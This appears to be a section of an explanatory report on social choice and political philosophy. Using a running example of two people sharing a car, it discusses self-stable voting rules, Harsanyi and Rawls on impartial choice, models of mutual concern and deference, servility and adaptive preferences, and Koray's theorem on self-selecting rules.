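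In the example above, majority rule is self-stable. Only Ana would rather have unanimity, and only Ben would rather let any one member make a change, but replacing majority rule takes two votes. Unanimity is self-stable too, because Ana can block the switch to majority rule that Dina and Ben would prefer. The group could keep either rule indefinitely, depending on which it started with. Barbera and Jackson say that they are explaining which rules last, and do not claim that these rules are best.

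With three people, majority rule is always self-stable under Barbera and Jackson's assumptions. Raising the threshold from two votes to three changes the outcome only when exactly two people favour a proposal and one opposes it. The change therefore benefits only someone who is more likely than not to be that lone opponent, and at most one person can be. Similarly, lowering the threshold to one benefits only someone who is more likely than not to be the lone supporter when exactly one person favours a proposal.

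Larger groups may have no self-stable rule. Suppose a group has five members. Three each favour a change with probability 2/3, one with probability 1/2, and one with probability 1/3. The table gives each person's chance of getting their way.

| Votes needed | Each of the three at 2/3 | The one at 1/2 | The one at 1/3 | What happens if they vote on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.679 | 0.512 | 0.346 | All five prefer two votes |
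| Two | 0.722 | 0.580 | 0.426 | Two people prefer three votes, and two are enough |
| Three | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.605 | Three people prefer two votes, and three are enough |
| Four | 0.556 | 0.673 | 0.741 | Four people prefer three votes, and four are enough |
| Five | 0.383 | 0.549 | 0.716 | All five prefer four votes |

The rule would allow the group to switch between thresholds of two and three votes forever. In practice the group might not, since the three members who want to lower the threshold from three to two would each gain less than one percentage point.

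Barbera and Jackson's remedy is a second rule for changing the first. They call the two rules together a constitution, and it is self-stable if no alternative to the ordinary rule is preferred by enough people to meet the second rule's threshold for change. The five members could use majority rule for ordinary business and require four votes to change that rule. The three who would prefer a threshold of two would then be one vote short.

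Barbera and Jackson prove that every group has at least one self-stable constitution. A group can get one by requiring unanimity for amendments and adopting any one member's favourite rule, since that member will never vote to replace it. Stability is therefore little reason to favour a rule, because the member could be the most unreasonable person in the group. A more familiar constitution, which uses majority rule for ordinary business and requires two-thirds for amendments, isn't self-stable in every society.

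California's rule for school bonds was a real example of instability. Until 2000, a bond needed the approval of two-thirds of those voting, but a simple majority could change that requirement. That year, 53.4 percent voted to lower it to 55 percent, a majority too small to pass a school bond under either rule.

Barbera and Jackson also consider a vote on the rule when people already know which side they are on. They show that if the rule requires a majority or more, such a vote can't affect the outcome. If a proposal has enough support to pass, its opponents are too few to raise the threshold, and if it doesn't, its supporters are too few to lower the threshold. A group that reviews its rule only after a dispute has begun may therefore be too late to change how that dispute is settled.

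### Whether a complete veil would guarantee agreement

Real people nearly always know something about their leanings, so some philosophers and economists have asked what people would choose if they knew nothing about who they were. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both started from roughly this idea but reached different rules, even though a complete veil would remove the differences that divide Ana from Ben.

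In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi distinguished a person's actual preferences, which may favour himself and his friends, from his ethical preferences. Ethical preferences are those he would have if he thought impartially, as though he had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. They resemble what this report calls global preferences, except that they rank whole social arrangements as well as rules for settling conflicts.

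Harsanyi's argument for average utility is short. Suppose there are *n* people and an arrangement gives them utilities *U*₁ to *U*ₙ. Someone with an equal chance of being each of them, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances, has an expected utility of:

(*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ) / *n*

A rational person maximises expected utility, Harsanyi argued, so an impartial one should choose the arrangement with the highest average.

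In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described people who choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their class, their talents, their aims in life or how much they dislike risk. Rawls argued that they should compare arrangements by the prospects of the worst-off group. His main reasons were that they have no basis for assigning probabilities to their possible positions, that they care little about what they might gain above a decent minimum, and that some alternatives could leave them in a position nobody could accept.

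In the car example, suppose the drivers know that one of them will have the greater stake on nine Saturdays in ten, but not which one. Greater stake is worth 9 to one driver and 1 to the other, an average of 5. Turns is worth 4.8 and 3.2, an average of 4. Someone who followed Harsanyi would choose greater stake, and someone who looked only at the worse-off driver would choose turns, since 3.2 is more than 1. Looking only at the worse-off driver isn't quite Rawls's own view, because he meant his principle for a society's basic institutions and measured people's prospects by things like income and opportunities rather than utility.

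Harsanyi replied in 1975 that looking only at the worst case leads to absurd choices. A New Yorker choosing between a dull local job and a much better one in Chicago would have to take the dull one, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Rawls could answer that people take risks like this within a life they already find tolerable, whereas a choice of basic institutions may decide whether their lives are tolerable at all. That difference makes caution reasonable, but it doesn't seem to justify ignoring probabilities altogether.

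They also disagreed about what the utilities measure. Harsanyi derived them from people's choices between gambles, so he thought the utilities already accounted for any reasonable dislike of risk. Sen objected that numbers constructed to explain how people gamble may not measure how well off those people are. If Sen is right, an impartial person might agree with everything Harsanyi says about gambles and still give the worse-off driver more weight than the average does.

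The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups of students to choose a principle for distributing income before they knew what they would earn. *Choosing Justice* (1992) reports that most groups chose to maximize average income subject to a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose to maximize the lowest income. Most groups therefore agreed on a principle that was neither Harsanyi's nor Rawls's. However, the students knew who they were and had only a modest sum of money at stake.

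If nothing distinguishes the people behind a complete veil, and they all reason in the same way, they must all reach the same conclusion. Rawls acknowledged this and said that we could just as well consider the choice of one person picked at random. But then the rule chosen depends on how we describe that person. Ana and Ben could both want to choose impartially and still disagree about whether an impartial person should be as cautious as Rawls thought.

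### When impartial people compare lives differently

In Harsanyi's argument, Ana imagines being Ben, with Ben's tastes, and compares that with being herself. Philosophers call the resulting preferences *extended preferences* because they rank combinations of a person's circumstances and what that person is like. For example, Ana might prefer being Ana with the car to being Ben with the car, or the reverse.

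Two impartial people may disagree about how much each of them would benefit from something. Suppose Ana wants the car to go walking alone in the hills, and Ben wants it to visit friends. Ana thinks having the car is worth 10 to someone with her life and tastes, and 6 to someone with Ben's. Ben thinks solitude is less rewarding than Ana does, even for people who love it, and puts the figures at 5 and 6. Each chooses as if equally likely to be either person. Ana concludes that the car should go to her, and Ben concludes that it should go to him. Both may be biased, but they needn't be, since either could hold the same view of solitude and company after trading places.

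Harsanyi thought that full information would remove such differences, because the same psychological laws govern everyone. In his view, two people who understood how upbringing and circumstances shape tastes should rank lives in the same way. The philosopher John Broome replied in a 1993 paper, *A Cause of Preference Is Not an Object of Preference*, that knowing why someone has a preference doesn't make others share it. Ana and Ben might agree on exactly why she loves the hills and he loves company, and still disagree about which life is better to have.

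If extended preferences differ, we could try to combine them into a single standard for comparing lives. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman, in *Aggregating Extended Preferences* (2017), show that this runs into a problem closely related to Arrow's theorem. They consider several solutions and recommend giving up one of Arrow's conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two.

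The Borda count, a voting method that gives each option points according to its place in each person's ranking, does not meet the condition. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fifteen people rank four options. One person changes her ranking without changing her view of which of two particular options is better, but the group's order for those two still reverses. If we combined extended preferences in this way, whether the car counts as worth more to Ana than to Ben could depend on how people rank a third life that has nothing to do with either of them. We might accept this in order to have a standard at all, but it would be difficult to explain to the person who loses.

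People behind a veil therefore have a practical reason to prefer turns or a coin toss, which don't require comparing people's stakes, even though favoring whoever has the greater stake could give everyone more on average. But this doesn't show that people should never compare stakes. If someone needs the car to get to hospital, few of us would toss a coin just because we can't say exactly how much worse it is to miss treatment than to miss a party.

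### Why the choice should bind people who now know their side

Suppose Ana would have agreed behind a veil of ignorance to take turns with the car, but she isn't behind one now and wants the car this Saturday. Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. He imagines that he owns a painting and would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. Nobody could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have done so on Monday.

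Contractarians, who judge rules by whether the people who live under them could agree to them, have two different replies. The first, which fits Buchanan and Tullock's approach, relies on agreements that people actually make. If Ana did agree to turns when she couldn't foresee this Saturday, she accepted the risk of losing the car in return for the chance of winning it. Her complaint is like that of someone who wants her insurance premium back because her house didn't burn down. She can regret the outcome without having any claim against Ben.

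This reply requires people to have actually agreed on a rule while they were actually uncertain which side they would be on. Ana and Ben can't recover their uncertainty about this Saturday, but they can still choose a rule for next spring. Legislatures sometimes do something similar. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in the pay of members of Congress can't take effect until after the next House election, so members who vote for a rise can't be sure they will receive it. The bargaining experiments also give some support to choosing early, since negotiators settled more often when they read the case before learning their side. But two people already in a dispute need a rule that can settle it now.

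The second reply is Rawls's, and it doesn't rely on any agreement. He accepts that nobody made the contract, and treats the veil as a way of setting aside considerations we already regard as irrelevant. If Ana thinks that being Ana is no reason why she should get the car, she can ask what she would choose if she didn't know who she was. She is bound by the answer because it follows from something she believes now. Dworkin's painting example is no objection, since the owner never thought the painting's value was irrelevant to its price.

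A veil of this kind binds only people who agree that the facts it hides shouldn't count. Suppose Ben had bought the car with his own money. If he and Ana didn't know who had paid, they might well choose to take turns, and Ben could reasonably complain that the veil had hidden the most important fact. Robert Nozick made a similar objection to Rawls in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that people behind the veil divide goods as though the goods had appeared from nowhere, when in fact someone made them and may already be entitled to them. Ana could reply that she and Ben should choose a general rule about whether people own what they buy before asking how to share cars. They would then agree on the car only if they first agreed that payment should count.

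## When the shared norm is to give way

Ana and Ben can usually settle who gets the car if they agree on a rule and on the facts, but a rule of giving way is an exception. *Deference* is a global preference for giving way to another person's want, either always or under stated conditions. If Ana and Ben both hold this preference, each may give way to the other, which leaves unsettled who gets the car on Saturday.

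### Two people who each want what the other wants

Suppose Ana wants whatever Ben wants, and Ben wants whatever Ana wants. To find out what Ana wants, we have to look up Ben's answer, which sends us back to hers:

Ana's answer → Ben's answer → Ana's answer → …

If each person wants only what the other wants, their preferences are like two pointers that each hold only the other's address. Both could say that Ana should have the car, that Ben should, or that it should stay in the garage, and each would still want what the other wants. Every outcome fits the norm, so the norm doesn't select one.

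Asking each of them what they would want if the other had no view does not settle who gets the car. Both would say that they want it, and if each then gives way to the other's answer, Ana insists that Ben take the car and Ben insists that Ana take it.

| What each gives way to | Ana's answer | Ben's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other's final answer | Whatever Ben says | Whatever Ana says | Every outcome fits |
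| The other's own want | Ben should have it | Ana should have it | The conflict returns, with sides swapped |

Serving each other's wants works better when each person controls something the other would like. *Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a jazz lover and a classical music lover who each buy a recording for their wedding anniversary. Each buys the other's favourite music, and both are pleased. The paper studies such outcomes, called Berge equilibria, in which no one's partners could make him better off by acting differently.

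Some games, such as Gibbard's puzzle about matching clothes, have no such outcome. If each person tries to please the other, the one who likes to differ tries to match, and vice versa. Each keeps changing clothes in response to the other, just as they did when they were selfish.

Deference can also leave both people worse off. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) uses a simple model to show that altruistic people can have coordination problems that selfish people wouldn't have. If Ana and Ben each leave the car keys for the other, they may both take the bus while nobody uses the car.

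### A model of mutual concern

Most considerate people don't want only what the other person wants. They care about their own benefit and also, to some degree, about the other's. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studies what follows when each person's utility depends on his own consumption and on other people's utility. In the simplest case, with two people, let *v*₁ be Ana's own benefit and *v*₂ be Ben's. Ana puts a weight of *a* on Ben's utility, and Ben puts a weight of *b* on hers:

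- *U*(Ana) = *v*₁ + *a* × *U*(Ben)
- *U*(Ben) = *v*₂ + *b* × *U*(Ana)

Each line refers to the other, as the pointers did, but each now also contains a benefit of the person's own. Replacing *U*(Ben) in the first line with the whole of the second gives:

*U*(Ana) = *v*₁ + *av*₂ + *ab* × *U*(Ana)

Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − *ab* gives Ana's utility, and the same steps give Ben's:

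- *U*(Ana) = (*v*₁ + *av*₂) / (1 − *ab*)
- *U*(Ben) = (*v*₂ + *bv*₁) / (1 − *ab*)

This makes sense only if *ab* is below 1. Ana is glad that Ben is glad that she is glad, and so on, and each round trip multiplies the effect by *ab*. The effects add up to a finite amount if *ab* is below 1, but otherwise they repeat or grow without end.

The car is worth 10 to Ana and 6 to Ben. 1 − *ab* is 0.75 if both weights are 0.5, and 0.36 if both are 0.8.

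| Both weights | Ana's utility if she has the car | Ana's utility if Ben has it | Ben's utility if Ana has it | Ben's utility if he has it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 | Each wants the car |
| 0.8 | 27.8 | 13.3 | 22.2 | 16.7 | Both want Ana to have it |

Ben gives way if *b* times 10 is more than 6, which requires a weight above 0.6. Ana would give way only if *a* times 6 were more than 10, which requires a weight above 1.67. Mutual concern therefore leads to the same outcome here as the greater-stake rule, without anyone having to impose it.

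The denominator, 1 − *ab*, is the same whoever gets the car, so it changes the size of the utilities but not their order. Ana's choice depends on *v*₁ + *av*₂, which doesn't contain Ben's weight. GuySrinivasan worked through the same model in *Taking into account another's preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and was bothered by this result because he felt that how much the other person cares about you ought to make a difference. Ben's concern for Ana does make her happier, but it gives her no extra reason to keep the car or to hand it over.

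#### Equal stakes

If the car is worth 10 to each of them, Ana compares 10 with 10*a*, and Ben compares 10 with 10*b*, where *a* and *b* are the weights they put on each other's benefit. Each still wants the car if both weights are below 1. If both are exactly 1, neither minds who gets it, and they again have to ask each other what to do.

A middle option can settle the conflict. GuySrinivasan describes two people choosing between burgers, sandwiches and an Italian meal. Suppose burgers are worth 10 to Ana, Italian food 8 and sandwiches 2, and that Ben's figures are the same with burgers and sandwiches exchanged. If each adds half of the other's value to their own, Ana gives burgers 10 + 1 = 11 and Italian food 8 + 4 = 12. Ben also puts Italian food first, so they agree, although each would have chosen something else if they had counted only their own preferences. Two people who want the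 same car on the same Saturday have no such compromise unless they can share the ride.

#### When each cares more about the other

The formula breaks down if the weights are too large. With both weights at 2, it gives Ana a utility of −3.3 when she gets the car, although she wants the car and Ben is happy for her. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, call such solutions absurd, because a larger benefit for either person lowers the utility of both. Carreon-Jimenez, MacDonald and colleagues, in *Paradox of love and how religion seems to avoid it*, take the negative numbers more literally, as a sign that intense love can make people miserable. That conclusion seems too strong, because the infinite sum behind those numbers has no finite total.

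We can avoid the problem by letting people care about each other's own benefit instead of each other's whole utility. Ana then ranks outcomes by *v*₁ + *av*₂, as before, but *a* can be any size. With both weights at 2, Ana values having the car herself at 10 and Ben having it at 12. Ben values Ana having it at 20 and having it himself at 6. Each wants the other to take the car, so they still have a conflict. Bergstrom had earlier posed a similar puzzle in *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other. If they love each other enough, each wants the other to have the larger plate.

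With stakes of 10 and 6, this reversed conflict arises only if *a* is above 10/6 and *b* is above 6/10, which makes their product greater than 1. It therefore can't arise where Bergstrom's formula works. With equal stakes, it arises when both weights exceed 1.

#### What the weights assume

All these figures are meaningful only if Ana and Ben can compare their stakes on a common scale. If we measured Ben's benefit in units half as large, his 6 would become 12, and the weight at which he gives way would rise from 0.6 to 1.2, even though nothing about him had changed.

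People also probably care too little about each other for the model to settle many conflicts. The economists Leora Friedberg and Steven Stern studied a survey of more than 4,000 married couples in the United States. According to UVA Magazine's *Love Among the Equations* (2015), their first model assumed that spouses bargained selfishly, and it predicted too many divorces. They then allowed spouses to care about each other, and estimated that on average a person would give up one unit of happiness to make their spouse 10 units happier. That is a weight of about 0.1, at which Ben would hand over the car only if Ana's stake were more than ten times his. Although the estimate depends on their model of how couples bargain, and concern probably varies a great deal between couples, 0.1 is far below 0.6.

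### Giving way to someone who never does

Suppose Ana cares about Ben with a weight of 0.9, and he doesn't care about her at all. If she gets the car, her utility is 10 and his is 0. If he gets it, hers is 5.4 and his is 6. Ana wants the car and her own stake is larger, but an outsider who added up their utilities would give it to Ben, by 11.4 to 10, because she cares about him and he doesn't care about her.

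Bergstrom (2006), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, argues that when people's concern for others respects what those others want for themselves, we should add up only their private valuations. That would give Ana the car, by 10 to 6. This rule stops an outsider from using Ana's kindness against her, but it doesn't help if she hands over the keys herself every time Ben asks.

Some people will give way even to someone who has just treated them badly. Colman and colleagues report an experiment, published by Batson and Ahmad in 2001, in which people chose whether to cooperate with a partner who had already refused to cooperate with them. The experimenters led some of them to feel empathy for the partner, who had recently been through a painful break-up. Of these people, 45 percent cooperated, compared with none in the control group.

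To see what unconditional deference costs over time, suppose again that each is equally likely to have the greater stake on any Saturday, at 10 to the other's 6. A person who defers lets the other have the car when the other's stake is greater. If both claim it, they toss a coin. Their average benefits per Saturday, leaving out any concern for each other, are:

| | Ben defers | Ben never defers |
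|---|---|---|
| **Ana defers** | 5 each | Ana 2.5, Ben 6.5 |
| **Ana never defers** | Ana 6.5, Ben 2.5 | 4 each |

Ana and Ben face a prisoner's dilemma. They both do better if both defer than if neither does, but each gets more by never deferring, whatever the other does.

The philosopher David Gauthier's solution, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), was the "constrained maximizer", who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return and pursues her own interests with everyone else. Ana would give way to Ben's greater stake if she expected him to give way to hers, and otherwise claim the car. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become such a person, because others can then safely cooperate with her.

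This depends on how well people can recognise each other's dispositions. Gauthier assumed that people are neither transparent nor opaque but "translucent", so others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing. Suppose half the people Ana might share a car with are conditional deferrers and half never defer. Let *p* be the chance that two conditional deferrers recognise each other, and *q* the chance that someone who never defers fools a conditional deferrer. When recognition fails between two conditional deferrers, both claim the car. Their average benefits are:

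- **Conditional deferrer:** 4 + 0.5*p* − 0.75*q*
- **Person who never defers:** 4 + 1.25*q*

A person does better by deferring conditionally than by never deferring if *p* is more than four times *q*. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.1, a conditional deferrer averages about 4.33 and a person who never defers about 4.13. If *q* rises to 0.3, the averages are about 4.18 and 4.38, so the deferrer would do better to stop. The ratio of *p* to *q* has to be higher when few others defer. If only one person in ten is a conditional deferrer, *p* has to be more than 16 times *q*.

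Conditional deference can also bring back the loop. If Ana will give way only if Ben will, and Ben will give way only if Ana will, then it is consistent for both to give way or for neither to. Someone has to go first. Ana can risk that with Ben because they share the car every week, so she loses at most one Saturday by giving way once and soon finds out whether he returns the favour, which she may never find out with a stranger.

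Ana may also need a reason to keep her side once Ben has kept his. Gauthier thought that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Critics, including Parfit, have denied this, since a disposition can be useful even if it sometimes makes one act irrationally. This objection matters less if Ana thinks deferring to the greater stake is fair. She then needs assurance that Ben won't exploit her, but not a selfish reason to keep the arrangement.

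### Overstated stakes

If the car goes to whoever has the greater stake, anyone who wants it has a reason to exaggerate. Ben can say that his beach trip is worth 50, and Ana can hardly check. If she suspects he is exaggerating, she may exaggerate too, and then neither learns much from what the other says.

People are less tempted to lie when they care about each other. Suppose Ana gives Ben's benefit 0.8 times the weight of her own, her stake is 6 and his is 10. If she lies and gets the car, she gains 6 but loses 0.8 × 10 = 8 through her concern for him, so she tells the truth. If her stake were 9, she would gain by lying. People with a weight of 0.8 are therefore tempted to lie only when the stakes are fairly close, and if the wrong person then gets the car, the loss is less than 20 percent of the greater stake. With a weight of 0.1, a person gains by lying even if the other person's stake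 is nine times as large.

People can also misjudge each other's stakes even when no one lies. According to the University of Virginia's *Economists Find Rare Empirical Evidence of Love in Unique Marriage Survey*, 7.3 percent of the couples Friedberg and Stern studied divorced. The rate was between 9 and 11.7 percent where one spouse overestimated how unhappy the other would be if they separated, and higher where the mistake was large. Misjudgment may not have caused those divorces, since couples in failing marriages probably also talk less. But if married people make such mistakes about the marriage itself, Ana could easily make one about the beach.

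Ana and Ben could choose a procedure that leaves less to gain from lying, instead of trying to make people honest. Under Turns, reported stakes don't affect who gets the car, so exaggeration achieves nothing, but one person may take the car to the beach when the other needs it more. A less drastic option is to limit how often each person can call a Saturday important. If each had 26 such claims a year, Ana would waste one by using it on a trip she hardly cared about. The economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that, under fairly general conditions, rationing claims across many similar decisions can produce nearly the same result as honest reports.

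Divide-and-choose works for a batch of Saturdays. Ana divides the next four into two groups, and Ben picks a group. Suppose they value the days as follows:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

Ana doesn't know Ben's values, so she protects herself by pairing the first Saturday with the fourth and the second with the third, which makes each pair worth 12 to her. Ben takes the first and fourth, which are worth 14 out of 24 to him. Each of them gets at least half the value by their own reckoning, and neither has had to say how much is at stake for them or compare it with the other's stake.

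But Ana can do better if she knows Ben's values. She could offer him a choice between the fourth Saturday and the other three together, since each option is worth 12 to him. If he takes the fourth, perhaps because she offers to fill the tank, she gets three Saturdays worth a total of 22 to her. Ben still gets half by his own valuation, so the procedure limits what Ana can gain at his expense, but it doesn't make the split equal.

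### Deference and subordination

Suppose Ana sincerely says that Ben should have the car whenever he wants it, even though she wants it herself and doesn't expect to gain from giving it up. By the standards used so far, this is excellent evidence of an independent preference. But she may also be saying it because she has learned over years that her wants don't matter.

The philosopher Thomas Hill described such a person in *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973). His "deferential wife" buys the clothes her husband likes, entertains the guests he chooses and moves when his job requires it. She has few interests of her own, and counts them as less important than his. She is happy, and proud of serving her family well. Hill thinks something is wrong if she gives way because she doesn't understand that she has an equal claim, or because she places little value on her equal standing. He doesn't object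 to giving way itself, which people often do out of love. But Ana isn't giving Ben anything by letting him have Saturday if she believes it was already his.

Hill's account suggests a fairly light test, in which someone tells Ana plainly that she is entitled to half the Saturdays and may refuse, then sees whether she still wants to give way. This treats her as able to decide for herself once she knows this, but it can miss a person who agrees that she has rights and has never felt able to use one. A more searching question is whether Ana would expect Ben to give way if they swapped places. If she believes that wives should give way to husbands, she may say that in Ben's place she would take the car every time. That answer is consistent with her belief, so consistency alone can't show that she holds the belief freely.

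In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster looked instead at how people form preferences. A fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster used the term *adaptive preferences* for preferences that adjust in this way without the person noticing, and distinguished them from a deliberate decision to want less. He suggested that a change in what people can have should not reverse how they rank the options. We might then ask whether Ana would still put Ben's trips first if she had her own income and could afford a second car. But people also learn from new opportunities. If Ana started wanting to drive because she discovered that she enjoyed it, that wouldn't prove she had been deceiving herself before. To find out in practice, someone would also have to change her life considerably.

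Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), puts more weight on what people are able to do and be, such as being healthy, owning property and living as the equal of others. She describes Jayamma, an Indian labourer who carried bricks for less pay than men and didn't think of complaining. For Nussbaum, the absence of a complaint doesn't make the arrangement just. In the case of the car, her approach would mean checking whether Ana can drive, has a key and could take her turn without fearing Ben's reaction. Nussbaum doesn't insist that people use their opportunities, so Ana could have all of these and still let Ben take the car. But this approach requires someone other than Ana to decide which opportunities count.

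These tests become more paternalistic as they rely less on what Ana says, and they bring back the outside judge that the proposal was meant to avoid. They can also insult people who know what they are doing. The philosopher Uma Narayan argued in 2002, using the example of secluded Muslim women in Old Delhi, that women who comply with restrictive customs often have mixed reasons. They may dislike part of a custom, value another part and judge that the consequences of open defiance would be too severe. A person in this position is making a real choice among poor options, and overruling it doesn't give her better ones. Ana, too, may let Ben have the car because she prefers a quiet house to a fair rota. Her deference then reflects her wish to avoid an argument with Ben more than her view of how clashes should be settled.

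Ana and Ben could keep turns as the default and let her give up her Saturdays one at a time. Otherwise she would be giving up what she wants permanently, whereas Lewd still got to read the book after asking others not to count one of his preferences. With turns as the default, giving Ben this Saturday would not entitle him to the next, and Ana could change her mind without renegotiating the rule. This has little downside if she defers freely. If she is afraid to say no, she will probably hand over the keys every week anyway, and asking her what she really wants won't reveal much if Ben is in the room or if the person asking helped teach her the answer.

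## Whether the conflict moves up a level, and whether the levels end

When Ana and Ben both want the car, Ana wants it to go to whoever has more at stake, and Ben wants to take turns. They could look for a rule for choosing between these two rules, but Ana may favour one that selects her rule, and Ben one that selects his. They would then need another rule to settle that disagreement, and so on. Philosophers call such an endless series a *regress*. Critics say that asking people how they want conflicts settled only starts a regress, without settling the original conflict.

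### Two versions of the objection

The political scientist William Riker made the objection in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980). Majority voting can cycle, so that each option loses to another, but Kenneth Shepsle had recently argued that institutions such as committees keep outcomes stable. Riker answered that people also choose their institutions, based on the outcomes they expect, so those who keep losing under one set of rules will try to replace it. He called institutions "congealed tastes" and thought that they inherit any instability in people's tastes, although it may take longer to show.

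On this view, if Ana keeps losing important Saturdays under a turn-taking rule, she will stop arguing about Saturdays and start arguing about the rule. The argument assumes that she can tell which rules favour her, so it is weaker against a rule people choose before they know which side they will be on, and strongest against one they choose during a dispute. Once Hoffmann and Renes's participants knew their own stakes, they behaved much as Riker would predict.

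The other version doesn't depend on self-interest. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, ask what it would mean for an AI system to do what a person wants when the person's own goals conflict. They picture the person as a set of parts with different goals, plus some process that turns those goals into action, much as a voting rule does for a group. They argue that naive attempts to resolve the conflict by asking which goals the person wants to win "just move the problem up a meta level". The conflict is then between whole packages, each made up of some preferences and some views about those preferences. A package is a *fixed point* if further reflection by its own standards changes nothing. They suspect that people have many fixed points, possibly infinitely many.

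### When people want rules only for their results

Riker's version is easiest to test with derived preferences, since voting theory can show exactly what happens. Suppose nine people rank three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins, so A wins with four. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so B wins with 12 points, ahead of A with 8 and C with 7.

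Suppose the nine now choose between the two rules, and each person backs the rule whose result they prefer. The four who put A first back plurality. The other five all prefer B to A, so they back the Borda count. A plurality vote on the rules would therefore replace plurality with the Borda count, by five votes to four. Riker's point holds here, because the vote on rules amounts to a vote between A and B.

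The result also depends on which rules are on the list. Suppose someone adds a runoff, in which the two leading options go to a second vote. A and B go through and B wins five to four, so the runoff gives the same result as the Borda count. If three of B's five supporters back the Borda count and two back the runoff, plurality survives with four votes, the most of any rule. Anyone who wants A can therefore help plurality by proposing more rules that lead to B.

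A rule is *self-selecting* if it picks itself when the group uses it to choose among rules. The Borda count selected itself over plurality above, but it doesn't always. In an example from *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025), three people rank four options *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, and two rank them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Plurality picks *x* and the Borda count picks *y*. The three prefer *x*, so they back plurality. Between two options, the Borda count always picks the one the majority prefers, so here it selects plurality over itself.

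Even a rule that selects itself may settle nothing. Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give an example with 19 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | *a* | *c* | *b* | *d* |
| 4 | *b* | *a* | *c* | *d* |
| 5 | *c* | *a* | *b* | *d* |
| 6 | *d* | *b* | *a* | *c* |

The Borda count picks *a*, the runoff picks *c*, and plurality picks *d*. Option *b* is the *Condorcet winner*, meaning it beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, so a rule that always picks such an option picks *b*. People who care only about results will rank these four rules in the same order as the options they pick. If the group then uses each rule to choose among the four rules, each picks itself, and the same four-way split recurs at every higher level.

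#### Koray's theorem

The economist Semih Koray asked whether any voting rule always selects itself. His theorem, published in 2000, applies when there are three or more options, and concerns rules that meet three conditions:

- **Neutrality.** The rule ignores the names of the options. If everyone swaps *x* and *y* in their rankings, the rule swaps them in its result.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone puts the same option first, the rule picks it.
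- **Universal self-selection.** The rule picks itself from any finite list of neutral rules that includes it, however people rank the options. People rank rules by their results, and where two rules give the same result, it is enough that some way of breaking the tie lets the rule pick itself.

Koray proved that only a dictatorship, which always picks one person's favourite, meets all three conditions. A dictatorship selects itself because, if Ana is the dictator, the group uses whichever rule she likes best, and no rule serves her better than her own dictatorship. *Selection closedness and scoring correspondences* (2024) notes that self-selection alone also allows an anti-dictatorship, which always picks what one person likes least. The unanimity condition excludes that.

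A small example shows why fairer rules fail. Ana, Ben and Dina are choosing where to go on a trip together. Ana ranks the beach first, then the hills, then the town. Ben's order is hills, town, beach, and Dina's is town, beach, hills. If their rule picks the beach, they could compare that rule with "Dina decides", which would take them to the town. Ben and Dina both prefer the town to the beach, so they prefer "Dina decides". If their rule follows the majority between two options, it must pick "Dina decides" over itself. The same thing happens with "Ana decides" if the rule picks the hills, and with "Ben decides" if it picks the town. Koray's theorem also covers rules that don't follow the majority.

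Faulting a rule for losing to a dictatorship seems unfair. Koray and Slinko object that the test compares a rule with ridiculous rivals that no society would consider. They therefore look at rules that never pick an option if everyone prefers the same alternative, and compare them only with rivals of the same kind. If the list of rivals is varied enough, just one new type of rule passes. It removes every option that everyone ranks below the same alternative, then picks whichever remaining option a particular person likes least. Koray and Slinko find this less objectionable than it sounds, because the result depends on everyone's rankings.

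However, it doesn't help when there are only two people. Ben's favourite is always among the remaining options, and any option Ana likes less than that has been ruled out because it would be worse for both of them. The remaining option Ana likes least is therefore Ben's favourite, so the rule amounts to Ana always giving way to Ben.

#### Choosing between two rules at a time

Countries rarely choose a voting rule from a long list. New Zealand in 1993 and the United Kingdom in 2011 each held a referendum on keeping the existing rule or adopting one particular alternative. Koray's result does not depend on long lists, because *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves that a neutral rule passes every two-way contest if and only if it passes the full test. The main step is to show that a rule which passes every two-way contest never changes its choice when losing options drop out. If such a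 rule picked a rival from a long list, it would also pick that rival head to head, which contradicts its passing every two-way contest.

An exception applies to groups with a strong Condorcet winner, an option that more than half of all voters prefer to each of the others. Among neutral and unanimous rules that treat all voters alike, only the rule that picks this option always selects itself in such groups. A majority prefers this option to whatever a rival rule picks instead, so a majority votes to keep the rule. In the nine-voter example, B is a strong Condorcet winner, beating A by five to four and C by seven to two.

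By Craven's calculation, three people choosing among three options usually have a majority winner, so the exception covers many cases. But it hardly helps two people, because a majority of two is both of them. Ana and Ben have a strong Condorcet winner only if they both like the same option best.

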